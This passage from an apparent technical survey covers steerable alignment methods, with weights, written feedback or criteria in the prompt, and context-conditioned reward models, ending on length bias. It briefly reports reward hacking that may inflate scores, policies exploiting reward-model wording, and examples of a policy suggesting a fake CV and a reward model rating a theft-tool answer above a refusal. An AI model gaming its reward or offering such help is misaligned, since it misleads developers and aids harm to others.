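Before MO-ODPO, Dong, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia proposed putting the desired qualities in the prompt as an alternative to RLHF (*SteerLM*, 2023). Their method trains one model to rate answers for attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness. Developers use it to annotate existing datasets, then fine-tune the policy to reproduce each answer from its prompt and ratings. Users can then ask for the ratings they want.

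SteerLM learns mainly from answers already in the datasets. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes sampling from the policy itself as an optional single stage at the end. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method does not explicitly make the policy's answers match the requested ratings. It presents a revised version, SteerLM 2.0, which samples several answers and trains the policy towards the distribution of answers that fits the request.

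*Rewards-in-Context* (2024) puts reward values in the prompt. A reward value specifies a score to reach, whereas a weight specifies how much an objective matters relative to the others. The method relies on supervised fine-tuning, and in later rounds of training it samples new answers and keeps the best.

Prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning is the method closest to MO-ODPO. The policy receives the weights in its prompt, and training rewards it with the weighted sum of the scores. Gupta and colleagues adapted their version from *Personalized Soups* (2023), replacing its on-or-off weights with decimal ones.

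Rewarded Soups changes the policy's parameters instead of its prompt. Developers train one specialist policy for each objective, then take a weighted average of the specialists' parameters. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each parameter of the merged policy is 0.8 times the helpfulness specialist's value plus 0.2 times the harmlessness specialist's. The specialists never train on a balance between the objectives, and merging can require a lot of computation if every request comes with its own weights.

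| Method | What the user sets | What the setting changes | Main training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Attribute ratings | The prompt | Supervised fine-tuning on annotated answers |
| Rewards-in-Context | Reward values | The prompt | Supervised fine-tuning, with new answers in later rounds |
| Prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning | Weights | The prompt | Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum |
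| Rewarded Soups | Weights | The parameters | Reinforcement learning, once for each objective |
| MO-ODPO | Weights | The prompt | Online DPO on pairs ranked by the weighted sum |

### Results on dialogue and summaries

Gupta and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, for the reward models and the main policy, and repeated the experiments with a smaller policy, PaLM 2 XXS. They trained on HH-RLHF, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, and on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of posts to summarise. For TL;DR, one reward model scores the overall quality of a summary and favours full summaries, while the other scores whether the post supports the summary's claims and favours short ones.

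They ran each steerable policy at all eleven weight settings and plotted its average scores. The best settings form a Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. One front dominates another if it offers better trade-offs throughout.

MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning on both datasets and at both model sizes. Its settings were also evenly spaced along the front, so changing the weights changed the scores fairly predictably.

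The exception was a version of Rewarded Soups whose specialists trained with online DPO. It reached the highest score on each single objective, above MO-ODPO at every setting. But each specialist did badly on the objective it had not trained on, and the merged policies offered worse trade-offs than MO-ODPO. The specialists used the same loss as MO-ODPO and the same total training, with one epoch for each specialist and two for MO-ODPO. MO-ODPO's better trade-offs therefore seem to come from training one policy on many different weights.

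The amount of training affected steerability as well as quality. On TL;DR, MO-ODPO's results under different weights were close together after one epoch and spread out with more training. Rewards-in-Context reached a wide spread early but then stopped improving, which Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute to supervised fine-tuning.

All of these scores come from the reward models used in training, so reward hacking could have inflated them. As a check, Gupta and colleagues had another model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 of MO-ODPO's answers with each baseline's, at weights of 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8. To win a comparison, a method had to be better on one objective and at least tie on the other. They counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

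MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than the other methods'. The gap was larger on HH-RLHF than on TL;DR, and smallest against prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning. The low end of that range may be noise, since the gap would have a standard error of about 2.4 points if 60% of 1,000 comparisons produced a winner. The judge also didn't evaluate any answers written at balanced weights, so the evidence for the middle of the Pareto front comes only from the training reward models.

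### Why the sampling of weights matters

The training software draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1. The parameter α controls how even the shares are. At α = 1, every split is equally likely, while lower values favour lopsided splits and higher values favour nearly equal ones.

The table shows how often two settings would occur when there are two objectives, assuming the software rounds to the nearest tenth. Gupta and colleagues got their best results with α = 1 on HH-RLHF and 0.7 on TL;DR. The other two values illustrate the extremes.

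| α | All weight on one objective | Helpfulness weight of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 24% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | Less than 0.01% | 66% |

On HH-RLHF, a low α produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but not balance the two. In the earlier example of the user who wants to get into a car without the key, suppose the full instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0.1 and 0.9, and the partial answer about professional help scores 0.6 on both. The partial answer has the highest total only when the helpfulness weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. At α = 0.1, the weight would fall in that range in just one training step in twenty, while three in four would put all the weight on one objective.

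On TL;DR, the problem arose when α was high rather than low. The summaries moved towards a single trade-off, whatever the weights in the prompt, probably because a high α produces nearly equal weights, which rank most pairs of summaries the same way. The policy can then achieve a low loss without using the weights, and it is trained on almost no extreme ones.

In MO-ODPO, "mode collapse" means that the policy loses part of the range of trade-offs that its weights are supposed to control. Researchers often use the term slightly differently, as in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), for a policy that concentrates on a few high-scoring answers and suppresses others that are just as good.

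The policy uses the same parameters for every weight setting and trains for a limited time, so the settings sampled most often influence it most. With unlimited capacity and training, the sampling would hardly matter, because the best answers at 0.5/0.5 don't depend on how often that setting comes up. Raising α made the policy more steerable on HH-RLHF but less steerable on TL;DR, so developers have to tune the sampling for each task, as they would a learning rate. Gupta and colleagues don't explain why the tasks differed, so their results offer little guidance on where to start with a new one.

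### Later tests of weights in the prompt

How well a policy follows numbers in its prompt varies widely between experiments. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) compared several steerable methods on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their prompt-conditioned baseline used the same kind of written weights as MO-ODPO but was trained with a version of GRPO.

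Their own method, LambdaMix, gives each objective an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model. The weights determine both how the adapters are mixed to generate answers and how the rewards are weighted. Unlike the specialists in Rewarded Soups, the adapters are trained together. The table covers two of the four models tested. There are ten steps between the eleven settings, so across the two objectives, a method's scores could move in the wrong direction up to 20 times.

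| Model and method | Range of helpfulness scores | Range of harmlessness scores | Steps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights in prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 | 5 of 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, merged specialists | 0.51 | 0.73 | 4 of 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 of 20 |
| Olmo 3 7B, weights in prompt | 0.43 | 0.46 | 10 of 20 |
| Olmo 3 7B, merged specialists | 2.95 | 3.84 | 0 of 20 |
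| Olmo 3 7B, LambdaMix | 3.74 | 4.94 | 0 of 20 |

On Olmo, the weights in the prompt had no reliable effect, since half of the steps moved results in the wrong direction. Karouzos and Aletras point out that a policy has to learn how written priorities should affect its answers, whereas mixing adapters changes the policy directly.

This result does not refute Gupta and colleagues, because the baseline used a different algorithm and much less training. It generated 32,000 answers at eight per prompt, which covers only about 4,000 of the 38,641 training prompts. MO-ODPO's settings were still close together after a full epoch, so written weights may take longer to learn, and the baseline might have become more steerable with more training.

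LambdaMix also directly tests whether the condition has to affect both the policy and the reward. On Qwen3.5-9B, Karouzos and Aletras trained one version with varying adapter mixtures but fixed reward weights, and another with varying reward weights but a fixed mixture, then tested both at all eleven mixtures. Varying only one of the two removed most of the control. The range for helpfulness fell from 1.93 to 0.12 and 0.14 respectively, and the range for harmlessness fell from 1.98 to 0.11 and 0.17. In MO-ODPO, the condition affects both the policy and the reward because the same weights are used in the prompt and in the weighted sum of rewards.

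*One Model for All* (He, Yang et al., 2026) also gives the policy written weights, and adds a penalty when the policy's average scores stray too far from them. With this method, Multi-Objective Control, the scores followed the order of the requested weights. The method also handled weights that were not used in training, but these lay between trained weights and so tested only interpolation. Because the penalty treats weights as target scores, it can lower scores that are already high. If a policy averages 0.8 on both objectives and the weights are 0.5/0.5, the penalty pulls both scores down. When Karouzos and Aletras adapted the method to their own setup, its scores on Qwen3.5-9B varied by less than 0.2 on either objective.

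*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the same techniques to condition a single policy on how sensitive to risk it should be, rather than on the importance of each objective.

### What the weights cannot guarantee

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights can guide the outcome but do not guarantee it. In one example, a user asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. Given the same weights, with helpfulness at 0.8, MO-ODPO's policy advised against it and listed the risks, while the policy trained with prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning suggested a fake CV.

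The scores of single answers may not follow the weights even when average scores do. In an example from Karouzos and Aletras, LambdaMix's replies to a question about manipulative marketing scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness and 5.8 with equal weights, but the score rose to 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness.

A weighted sum also cannot favour every reasonable compromise. If the partial answer about the locked car scored 0.45 on both objectives instead of 0.6, its total would be 0.45 whatever the weights, while either the full instructions or the refusal would always score at least 0.5. The partial answer would never rank first, although neither alternative beats it on both objectives. He and colleagues cite this general weakness of weighted sums as a reason for their penalty.

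Developers who need a minimum standard can set one with *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, which maximises one main objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds, much as Safe RLHF limits average harm. With weights, by contrast, enough extra helpfulness can always compensate for a loss of harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras therefore recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful answers and restrict those settings where necessary.

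MO-ODPO's formula allows any number of objectives, but Gupta and colleagues tested only two at a time. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives have 11 possible settings, three have 66 and five have 1,001. With more objectives, each setting would come up less often in training, and the choice of α would probably matter more.

Someone also has to choose the weights. *Spectral Souping* (2026) notes that a new user's weights are generally unknown before they interact with the model, and that it is difficult to estimate those weights while training a policy to match them. Few people could say whether they want a helpfulness weight of 0.6 or 0.7, particularly when what those numbers mean depends on how a developer scaled the scores.

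### Written feedback as the condition

A sentence can express a preference even if no reward model exists for it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) conditions the policy on written feedback such as "correct and clear, though slightly verbose", an approach called a feedback-conditional policy.

In this method, a model writes an answer and a reviewer then comments on it, whereas MO-ODPO chooses the condition before asking for answers. The policy then learns to produce that answer when given the question and the comment. At test time, the user puts the comment they want the answer to receive before the question.

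In theory, the trained policy gives an answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · P(c | x, y),

where π₀ is the starting model and the second factor is the chance that answer y receives comment c. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time. The reviewer writes "correct and concise" about 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Conditioning on that comment gives correct answers a share of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%.

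Luo and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a fixed set of answers reviewed by GPT-5-nano. In a second, online stage, the model wrote new answers conditioned on favourable comments, and GPT-5-nano reviewed them. Training then used the new review as the condition, so an answer did not count as good if its new review was not favourable.

Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same reviewer, reached 38.4%. The difference is too small to show that either method is better, but at least on these tests, written comments can replace scores without an obvious loss.

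The policy also responded strongly to the feedback in its prompt. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it answered 68.5% correctly when the feedback was fully positive and 17.1% when it was fully negative. Feedback that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code to 74.3%, from 22.7% under positive feedback. By contrast, the standard instruction-tuned version of the model answered between 76.2% and 77.5% correctly whatever the feedback.

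Comments about length made the online stage unstable. When the policy was conditioned on praise such as "concise", it wrote short answers, the reviewer approved of them, and the next update made its answers even shorter. Luo and colleagues removed these comments from the conditions, and the answers then grew steadily longer.

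## Written criteria in place of fixed labels

A reward model can take a sentence as its condition, just as a policy can. InternLM2's reward model receives its label as text, but its training used one fixed system prompt for each domain. If a reward model could follow any written criterion, a developer could state a new standard in a sentence instead of collecting new comparisons. This works only if the model changes its ranking when a different response fits the new criterion better.

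### Preferences that reverse with the context

Most preference data cannot test whether a reward model follows a written criterion, because one answer tends to be better by any sensible criterion. Preference Bench, for example, attaches a criterion to each comparison, but a 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the recorded preference 89.4% of the time without seeing the criterion and 91.5% with it.

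In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets to remove this shortcut. Each prompt comes with two answers and two contexts. One context makes the first answer better and the other makes the second better, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance.

One prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers vitamin C, fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The second covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains. The first answer is better if the criterion is verified facts about nutrition and history, but the second is better if the criterion is coverage of the economic effect on the food industry.

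The datasets give each context in two forms. RPR Criteria states the standard directly, as above. RPR Scenarios describes the user's situation, and the model has to infer the standard. In the pizza example, one scenario describes a student with a project for a nutrition class, and another describes a student preparing for a business studies competition.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria, scenarios and answers. Pitis and colleagues gave it 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer and asked for two criteria that reasonable people might hold. The two could not be direct opposites, such as brevity and detail. GPT-4 Turbo then checked its own proposals and was told to reject doubtful ones. This left 10,167 pairs of contexts for training and 1,000 for testing. Pitis and colleagues judged 100 cases with criteria and 100 with scenarios without seeing the labels. They agreed with 97% of the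 labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

The filtering removed ambiguous cases, so the data is fairly easy, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge. It is also mostly in English and contains only single-turn conversations. A good score shows that a reward model can apply a criterion that clearly settles the comparison, but many real criteria leave room for doubt about which response is better.

### The cost of a wrong or missing label

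Judging in context means first choosing the context and then comparing the answers under it. Pitis and colleagues derived an upper bound on the total error by splitting it into the error from each step.

Let m(c) be the true margin between two answers in context c, meaning the first answer's score minus the second's. Let m̂(c) be the margin that the reward model predicts. If the true context is c but the reward model receives c′, the error is the size of m(c) − m̂(c′). Adding and subtracting m̂(c) gives

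m(c) − m̂(c′) = [m(c) − m̂(c)] + [m̂(c) − m̂(c′)].

The size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes, so

|m(c) − m̂(c′)| ≤ |m(c) − m̂(c)| + |m̂(c) − m̂(c′)|.

The first term on the right is the error the reward model would make with the correct context. The second is the change in its prediction when it receives the wrong context instead.

Suppose the true margin between the pizza essays is 2 for the student in the nutrition class. The reward model predicts 1.5 under the nutrition criterion and −1 under the business criterion. If it receives the business criterion by mistake, the limit is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, which is also the actual error. The wrong criterion accounts for 2.5 of that error and reverses the ranking. Improving the model's predictions under the nutrition criterion would not help, because it is scoring the essays under the business criterion.

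The limit can overstate the error, since the two errors sometimes cancel. If the wrong criterion had produced a margin of 2.5, the limit would be 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, but the actual error would be 0.5. If both criteria lead to the same prediction, mixing them up adds no error.

Without a label, the reward model is uncertain which context applies. If it averages its predictions over the two criteria with equal weight, the predicted margin is 0.25, an error of 1.75. The ranking is still correct, but only narrowly. In this example, a missing label is better than a wrong one. The averaging is a simplification, because a reward model trained on pooled comparisons tends to follow the Borda count instead.

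A more detailed context makes the comparison easier but is harder to choose correctly. At the extreme, a context could name the preferred answer. The comparison would then be trivial, but finding the right context would be as hard as writing the answer. A domain label such as "coding" is easy to assign to the Git question but does not determine which answer is better.

### Accuracy with the right context

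Pitis and colleagues tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model, based on Mistral, on about 34,000 comparisons. Around 20,000 came from the RPR training data, and the rest were ordinary comparisons with a general context such as "Overall quality". The table shows accuracy on the RPR test data.

| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, before tuning | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
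| Mistral reward model, after tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Without a context, every model scored close to 50%, as intended. Scenarios were harder than criteria, especially for models without the special training, because the model had to work out what the user needed.

GPT-4 Turbo did worse than a much smaller tuned model on data that GPT-4 Turbo itself had written, partly because of the scoring method. GPT-4 Turbo rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random. The tuned model was also trained on data from the same source as the test, so it could have picked up GPT-4 Turbo's writing habits.

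Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built, is a better check. It pairs the same question with different system prompts, which serve as the context. The tuned model scored 78.7%, compared with 67.9% before tuning and 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. The training therefore carried over to other data, but accuracy was about 20 points lower than on RPR Criteria.

### Reward models that ignore the criterion

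Pitis and colleagues also tried two perverse criteria on ordinary comparisons from Preference Bench and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. One described a game of nonsense and told the model to rate answers at random, so the model's ratings should agree with the usual preference about 50% of the time. The other asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor answers higher, so agreement should fall well below 50%.

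| Model | Random, Chatbot Arena | Random, Preference Bench | Prefer bad, Chatbot Arena | Prefer bad, Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 71.8% | 59.7% | 71.9% | 46.7% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 68.5% | 87.6% | 61.8% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 54.3% | 73.8% | 69.8% | 86.5% |
| Mistral reward model, before tuning | 66.7% | 80.8% | 64.8% | 50.5% |
| Mistral reward model, after tuning | 53.5% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 29.3% |
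| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 49.3% | 39.3% | 30.9% |

Many models largely kept their usual preference. On Preference Bench, Llama 3 Instruct 8B agreed with the recorded choice 88.3% of the time with no criterion and 86.5% of the time when told to prefer bad answers. Prometheus-2 did poorly even though its developers had trained it on 300,000 comparisons with criteria. Those criteria may rarely have reversed the usual preference, in which case training would have done little to teach the model to follow them.

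Tuning on RPR helped a great deal but did not solve the problem. When told to prefer bad answers on Chatbot Arena, the tuned model was close to chance instead of reversing its preference. Few developers would use such criteria, but many have legitimate reasons to go against the usual preference. For example, CoSA's written rules allow a games studio to show blood and dead bodies.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a more recent study, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used realistic criteria that clinicians wrote for the medical conversations in HealthBench. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model whether each answer met its criterion. When they reversed the criterion and left the answer unchanged, the verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. When they instead kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with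 one that violated it, the verdict flipped in 37.7% of cases. The judge therefore had trouble with the answers as well as the criteria. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, so some may not have been true opposites. The judge was also an ordinary chat model that had not been trained on reversed criteria.

Stronger models show a milder form of the same bias. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,794 real votes on creative and everyday questions. Two annotators re-examined 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them, so it would often be reasonable to prefer the other answer. Seven ordinary reward models agreed with the voters only 60.0% to 68.7% of the time on average.

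Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest criteria that would favour each answer, then tested whether other models could follow them. On new topics, GPT-4.1 was right 95.7% of the time when the criteria supported the voter's choice and 89.3% when they supported the other answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.1% and 83.3%. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to crowd preferences that the models learned in training. Their 4-billion-parameter model, trained on criteria supporting both answers, scored 97.0% and 97.5% respectively.

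This model read both answers together, whereas a reward model for PPO usually scores one answer at a time. A version that scored the answers separately reached only 78.4% and 76.0%. Jia and colleagues explain that a criterion such as in-depth analysis has no absolute standard, so it is easier to judge which answer has more of it. Separate scoring worked much better for Pitis and colleagues, but GPT-4 Turbo had written their answers to fit the criteria, and real answers rarely differ so clearly.

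### Who or what assigns the label

InternLM2's labels depend on a prompt's domain, and CoSA's come from authorised people. When neither source is available, a language model can guess the criterion, but this may help only a little. Chatbot Arena's voters did not record their reasons, so Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a criterion from the question and the two answers. This raised the tuned reward model's agreement with the voters from 77.2% to 78.1%.

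When GPT-4 was also shown which answer the voter had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9%. A developer could not provide this information for new answers, and the criterion may have revealed the choice. Even so, the 12.8-point gap suggests that finding the voter's criterion was harder than applying it.

A simple label can still be useful. For RewardBench, Pitis and colleagues wrote one general sentence for each part of the test, such as a request for working code without bugs. With these sentences, the tuned model's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.1%. Writing a sentence for each category is close to InternLM2's method, and it requires only that the developer know each prompt's task type.

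A model can also infer a lasting profile of a user from their earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play five invented users and label the RPR test data according to their profiles. Without a profile, the tuned reward model agreed with these labels 52.8% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo both played the users and inferred their profiles, so real people's profiles would probably be harder to infer.

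Criteria that people write for themselves may be incomplete, irrelevant or contradictory. To imitate this, Jia and colleagues changed a minority of the criteria in each case without changing the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on new topics when the criteria opposed the voter's choice.

| Model | Original criteria | Some removed | Irrelevant ones added | Some replaced by contrary ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
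| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 83.5% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Jia and colleagues' 4B model, trained without such changes | 96.2% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 89.5% |
| Jia and colleagues' 4B model, trained with them | 97.5% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 93.5% |

Contrary criteria were the most harmful to all three, as the pizza example would suggest. Training on imperfect criteria helped, but the model had most of its advantage over GPT-4.1 without it.

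### DeepSeek-GRM: principles that the reward model writes

DeepSeek-GRM does not need anyone to supply a criterion, because it writes its own. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe it as a generative reward model, meaning that it produces its judgement as text. It works as follows:

1. It reads the prompt and the answers and writes principles for judging them.
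2. It writes a critique of the answers based on those principles.
3. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10 in the critique, which the training software extracts.

For the Git question, the model might write that a good answer should give the correct command and warn about lost work. These principles then become part of its context, so they influence the critique and the scores.

Before training the model, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. They compared three conditions: no principles, principles that the judge wrote itself, and filtered principles. For the filtered set, they had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each case and kept the principles that led to the correct ranking.

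| Judge and test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hard chat comparisons | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, instruction following | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, hard chat comparisons | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction following | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles raised only Gemma's score on the chat comparisons and slightly lowered the other three scores. Filtered principles raised all four. The filter used the correct answers, so it could not work on new data, but the gains showed that better principles could improve the scores.

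Liu and colleagues trained the reward model to write better principles. They first fine-tuned it on judgements that matched known preferences, leaving out cases that were too easy. They then applied GRPO. When the model judged several answers, it earned +1 for giving the best one the highest score and −1 otherwise. This made it more likely to write principles that led to correct judgements.

The finished model, based on Gemma 2 27B, averaged 69.9% across four groups of reward-model tests, compared with 67.5% without principles. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.3% on the same tests, so the gain over a conventional design was small.

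Liu and colleagues improved the result with more computation, by sampling several judgements, each with its own principles, and adding up the scores. The average rose from 67.9% with one sample to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. It reached 72.8% when they used a second reward model to discard the weaker half of the 32 judgements. Adding up the scores resembles averaging over several possible contexts when the right one is unknown.

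DeepSeek-GRM is less suitable for conditional training than its use of principles might suggest. Each case in its training data has one correct verdict, so the model never learns that another purpose could reverse the ranking. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also object that users cannot replace DeepSeek-GRM's principles with their own. Liu and colleagues did not use the model to train a policy, and they acknowledge that its slow judgements hinder large-scale use in online training.

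### RewardAnything: principles that the developer writes

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have the developer supply the reward model's principle. They argue that a reward model should not pick a single best principle by itself, because different principles can justify different rankings of the same answers.

"RewardAnything" uses 200 handwritten principles covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, with 150 for training and 50 reserved for a new test, RABench. Each training example contains a principle, a prompt, several answers and a ranking of those answers under the principle. To produce the rankings, four language models scored and ordered the answers, and an algorithm looked for the longest ordering that enough of the models supported, such as three of the four.

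A ranked list of ten answers contains 45 pairs, and the roughly 4,000 training examples were equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs. RewardAnything also scores a whole list in one call to the model, while comparing ten answers pair by pair could take up to 45 calls.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. For each list of answers, the model writes its reasoning, scores every answer from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Its reward depends mainly on how well the scores and ranking match the reference, with a smaller part for correct format. Serious mistakes bring larger penalties, so if three answers have true scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is penalised more than swapping the last two.

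RABench tests the model on the 50 unseen principles. It has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. Yu and colleagues kept only rankings that two human annotators both accepted.

| Model | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything, supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |
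| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

RewardAnything applied unfamiliar principles nearly as well as GPT-4.1, and it needed the stated principle to do so. But GPT-4.1 and the three other judges supplied the reference rankings for both training and testing, so the results partly measure how closely RewardAnything matches those judges. The same team wrote all 200 principles to be clear and specific, so the test does not cover the vague criteria that ordinary users might write.

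Yu and colleagues also report a score of 86.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one in various styles. That was the best result in their comparison, but according to Wang and colleagues, another group, THU-KEG, traced a discrepancy in the figures to an inaccurate formula for the average. Averaging the four subject areas equally gives 83.1%, just below the 83.9% of RM-R1, a reward model with four times as many parameters.

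Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train a policy, applying GRPO to Qwen3-8B with 2,000 prompts and no preference data. Under a single written principle, the policy was to refuse harmful requests, answer safe ones and offer gentle alternatives when refusing. The trained policy refused slightly fewer of XSTest's safe prompts than the original model or a policy trained with the Skywork reward model. It still refused most harmful requests, and it offered alternatives more often. GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers on MT-Bench.

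This shows that a written principle can guide online training, although GPT-4.1 was again both a teacher and a judge. The experiment used one principle throughout, so it did not test whether a policy could switch between several principles.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a principle conflicts with safety. The principle is to tease the user gently, and the user asks how to steal a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave a plain refusal a score of 1 and gave a score of 2 to an answer that opened with a joke and then listed tools for the theft. Its ranking contradicted these scores by placing the refusal higher. Its standing instructions are to put the principle above general preferences but not to endorse harmful content. A developer who trained a policy on these scores would reward the answer that listed tools more than the refusal.

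### Free text compared with a fixed list

Written criteria can cover far more purposes than a fixed list of labels. Jia and colleagues extracted 95,511 distinct criteria from their data. When they used their reward model to rank 12 language models on everyday questions, the order changed greatly with the criterion. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last for detailed analysis, and the two swapped places for concise, readable answers.

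A much smaller vocabulary may be enough for many purposes. Wang and colleagues extracted principles from written human feedback on about 41,000 pairs of answers. Each principle came with a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer satisfied it. After filtering, about 33,000 principles remained, but only 1,414 were distinct, and more than half were single words such as "clarity". The filter kept only principles on which the annotators agreed, so it probably removed many unusual ones. Users can still supply their own principles to the resulting reward model.

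Short principles like these can be vague, and longer ones do not always fix the problem. Yu and colleagues tried several principles on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often longer and better formatted. RewardAnything scored 82.5% with a principle based only on accuracy and 81.6% with one that considered length only when accuracy was equal. It did notably worse when the principle gave accuracy and length equal weight. Asking for "accurate and detailed" answers worked less well than asking for good ones. Among the principles that varied in clarity, the best one explained what to do when the aims conflicted.

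A written criterion with several aims needs an order of priority or a set of weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of weighted sum as MO-ODPO, with a score for each written criterion, so someone still has to choose the weights.

Some systems separate criteria that a judge can check from those that need interpretation. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a language model write both "hard rules", based on explicit requirements in the prompt, and broader "principles". *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks answers by hard rules first and uses principles to break ties. The answers tied on the hard rules in 41% to 42% of pairs, and using the principles to break these ties selected the preferred answer 58% to 59% of the time. That is not far above chance, though tied pairs are probably harder to judge.

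Changes in wording are another source of error. *JudgeSense* (2026) proposes measuring this with 880 items, each judged under two versions of the same instruction. A score of 0.8 means that rewording alone changed one decision in five. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that reordering or paraphrasing a set of criteria had more effect on methods that relied directly on the original text, and less when the criteria were short and simple. Yu and colleagues leave RewardAnything's sensitivity to small wording changes for future research.

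This sensitivity could matter more in training than in testing, because the policy can exploit a phrase that makes the reward model overrate a certain kind of answer. Developers could reduce the risk by varying the wording during training, so that no single version determines every score. A fixed label's wording never changes, but the policy can still exploit any scoring errors it causes.

A reward model can use written criteria without much extra computation. The one that Pitis and colleagues tuned reads the criterion and the answer in one pass and returns a number, as InternLM2's does. Writing out reasoning takes more computation. RewardAnything may write up to 2,048 tokens for each list of answers, and without this reasoning its accuracy on RABench fell from 81.9% to 73.9%, less than three points above the model it started from. Developers may therefore have to choose between a fast reward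 model for familiar criteria and a slower one for unfamiliar criteria.

A fixed list of labels is also easier to test than written criteria. With ten labels, a developer can collect comparisons for each and check that the reward model changes its ranking when it should. The developer can test only a sample of the criteria users might write, and a criterion that opposes the usual preference may still have little effect on the ranking.

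## Length: a label in training and a correction in testing

A program can check a word limit by counting, which avoids much of the doubt about judges. Preference training tends to make answers longer even when nobody has asked for longer ones. To address this, some researchers put the desired length in the prompt during training, while others try to remove the effect of length from the reward or the test score.

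### Why preference training lengthens answers

The bias towards longer answers is small in the data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (human judgements of answers to open questions), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers ranked by votes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic preferences between chat replies). A longer answer may deserve to win because it contains more. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that raters also find complex answers hard to evaluate, and length is easier to see than a factual error.

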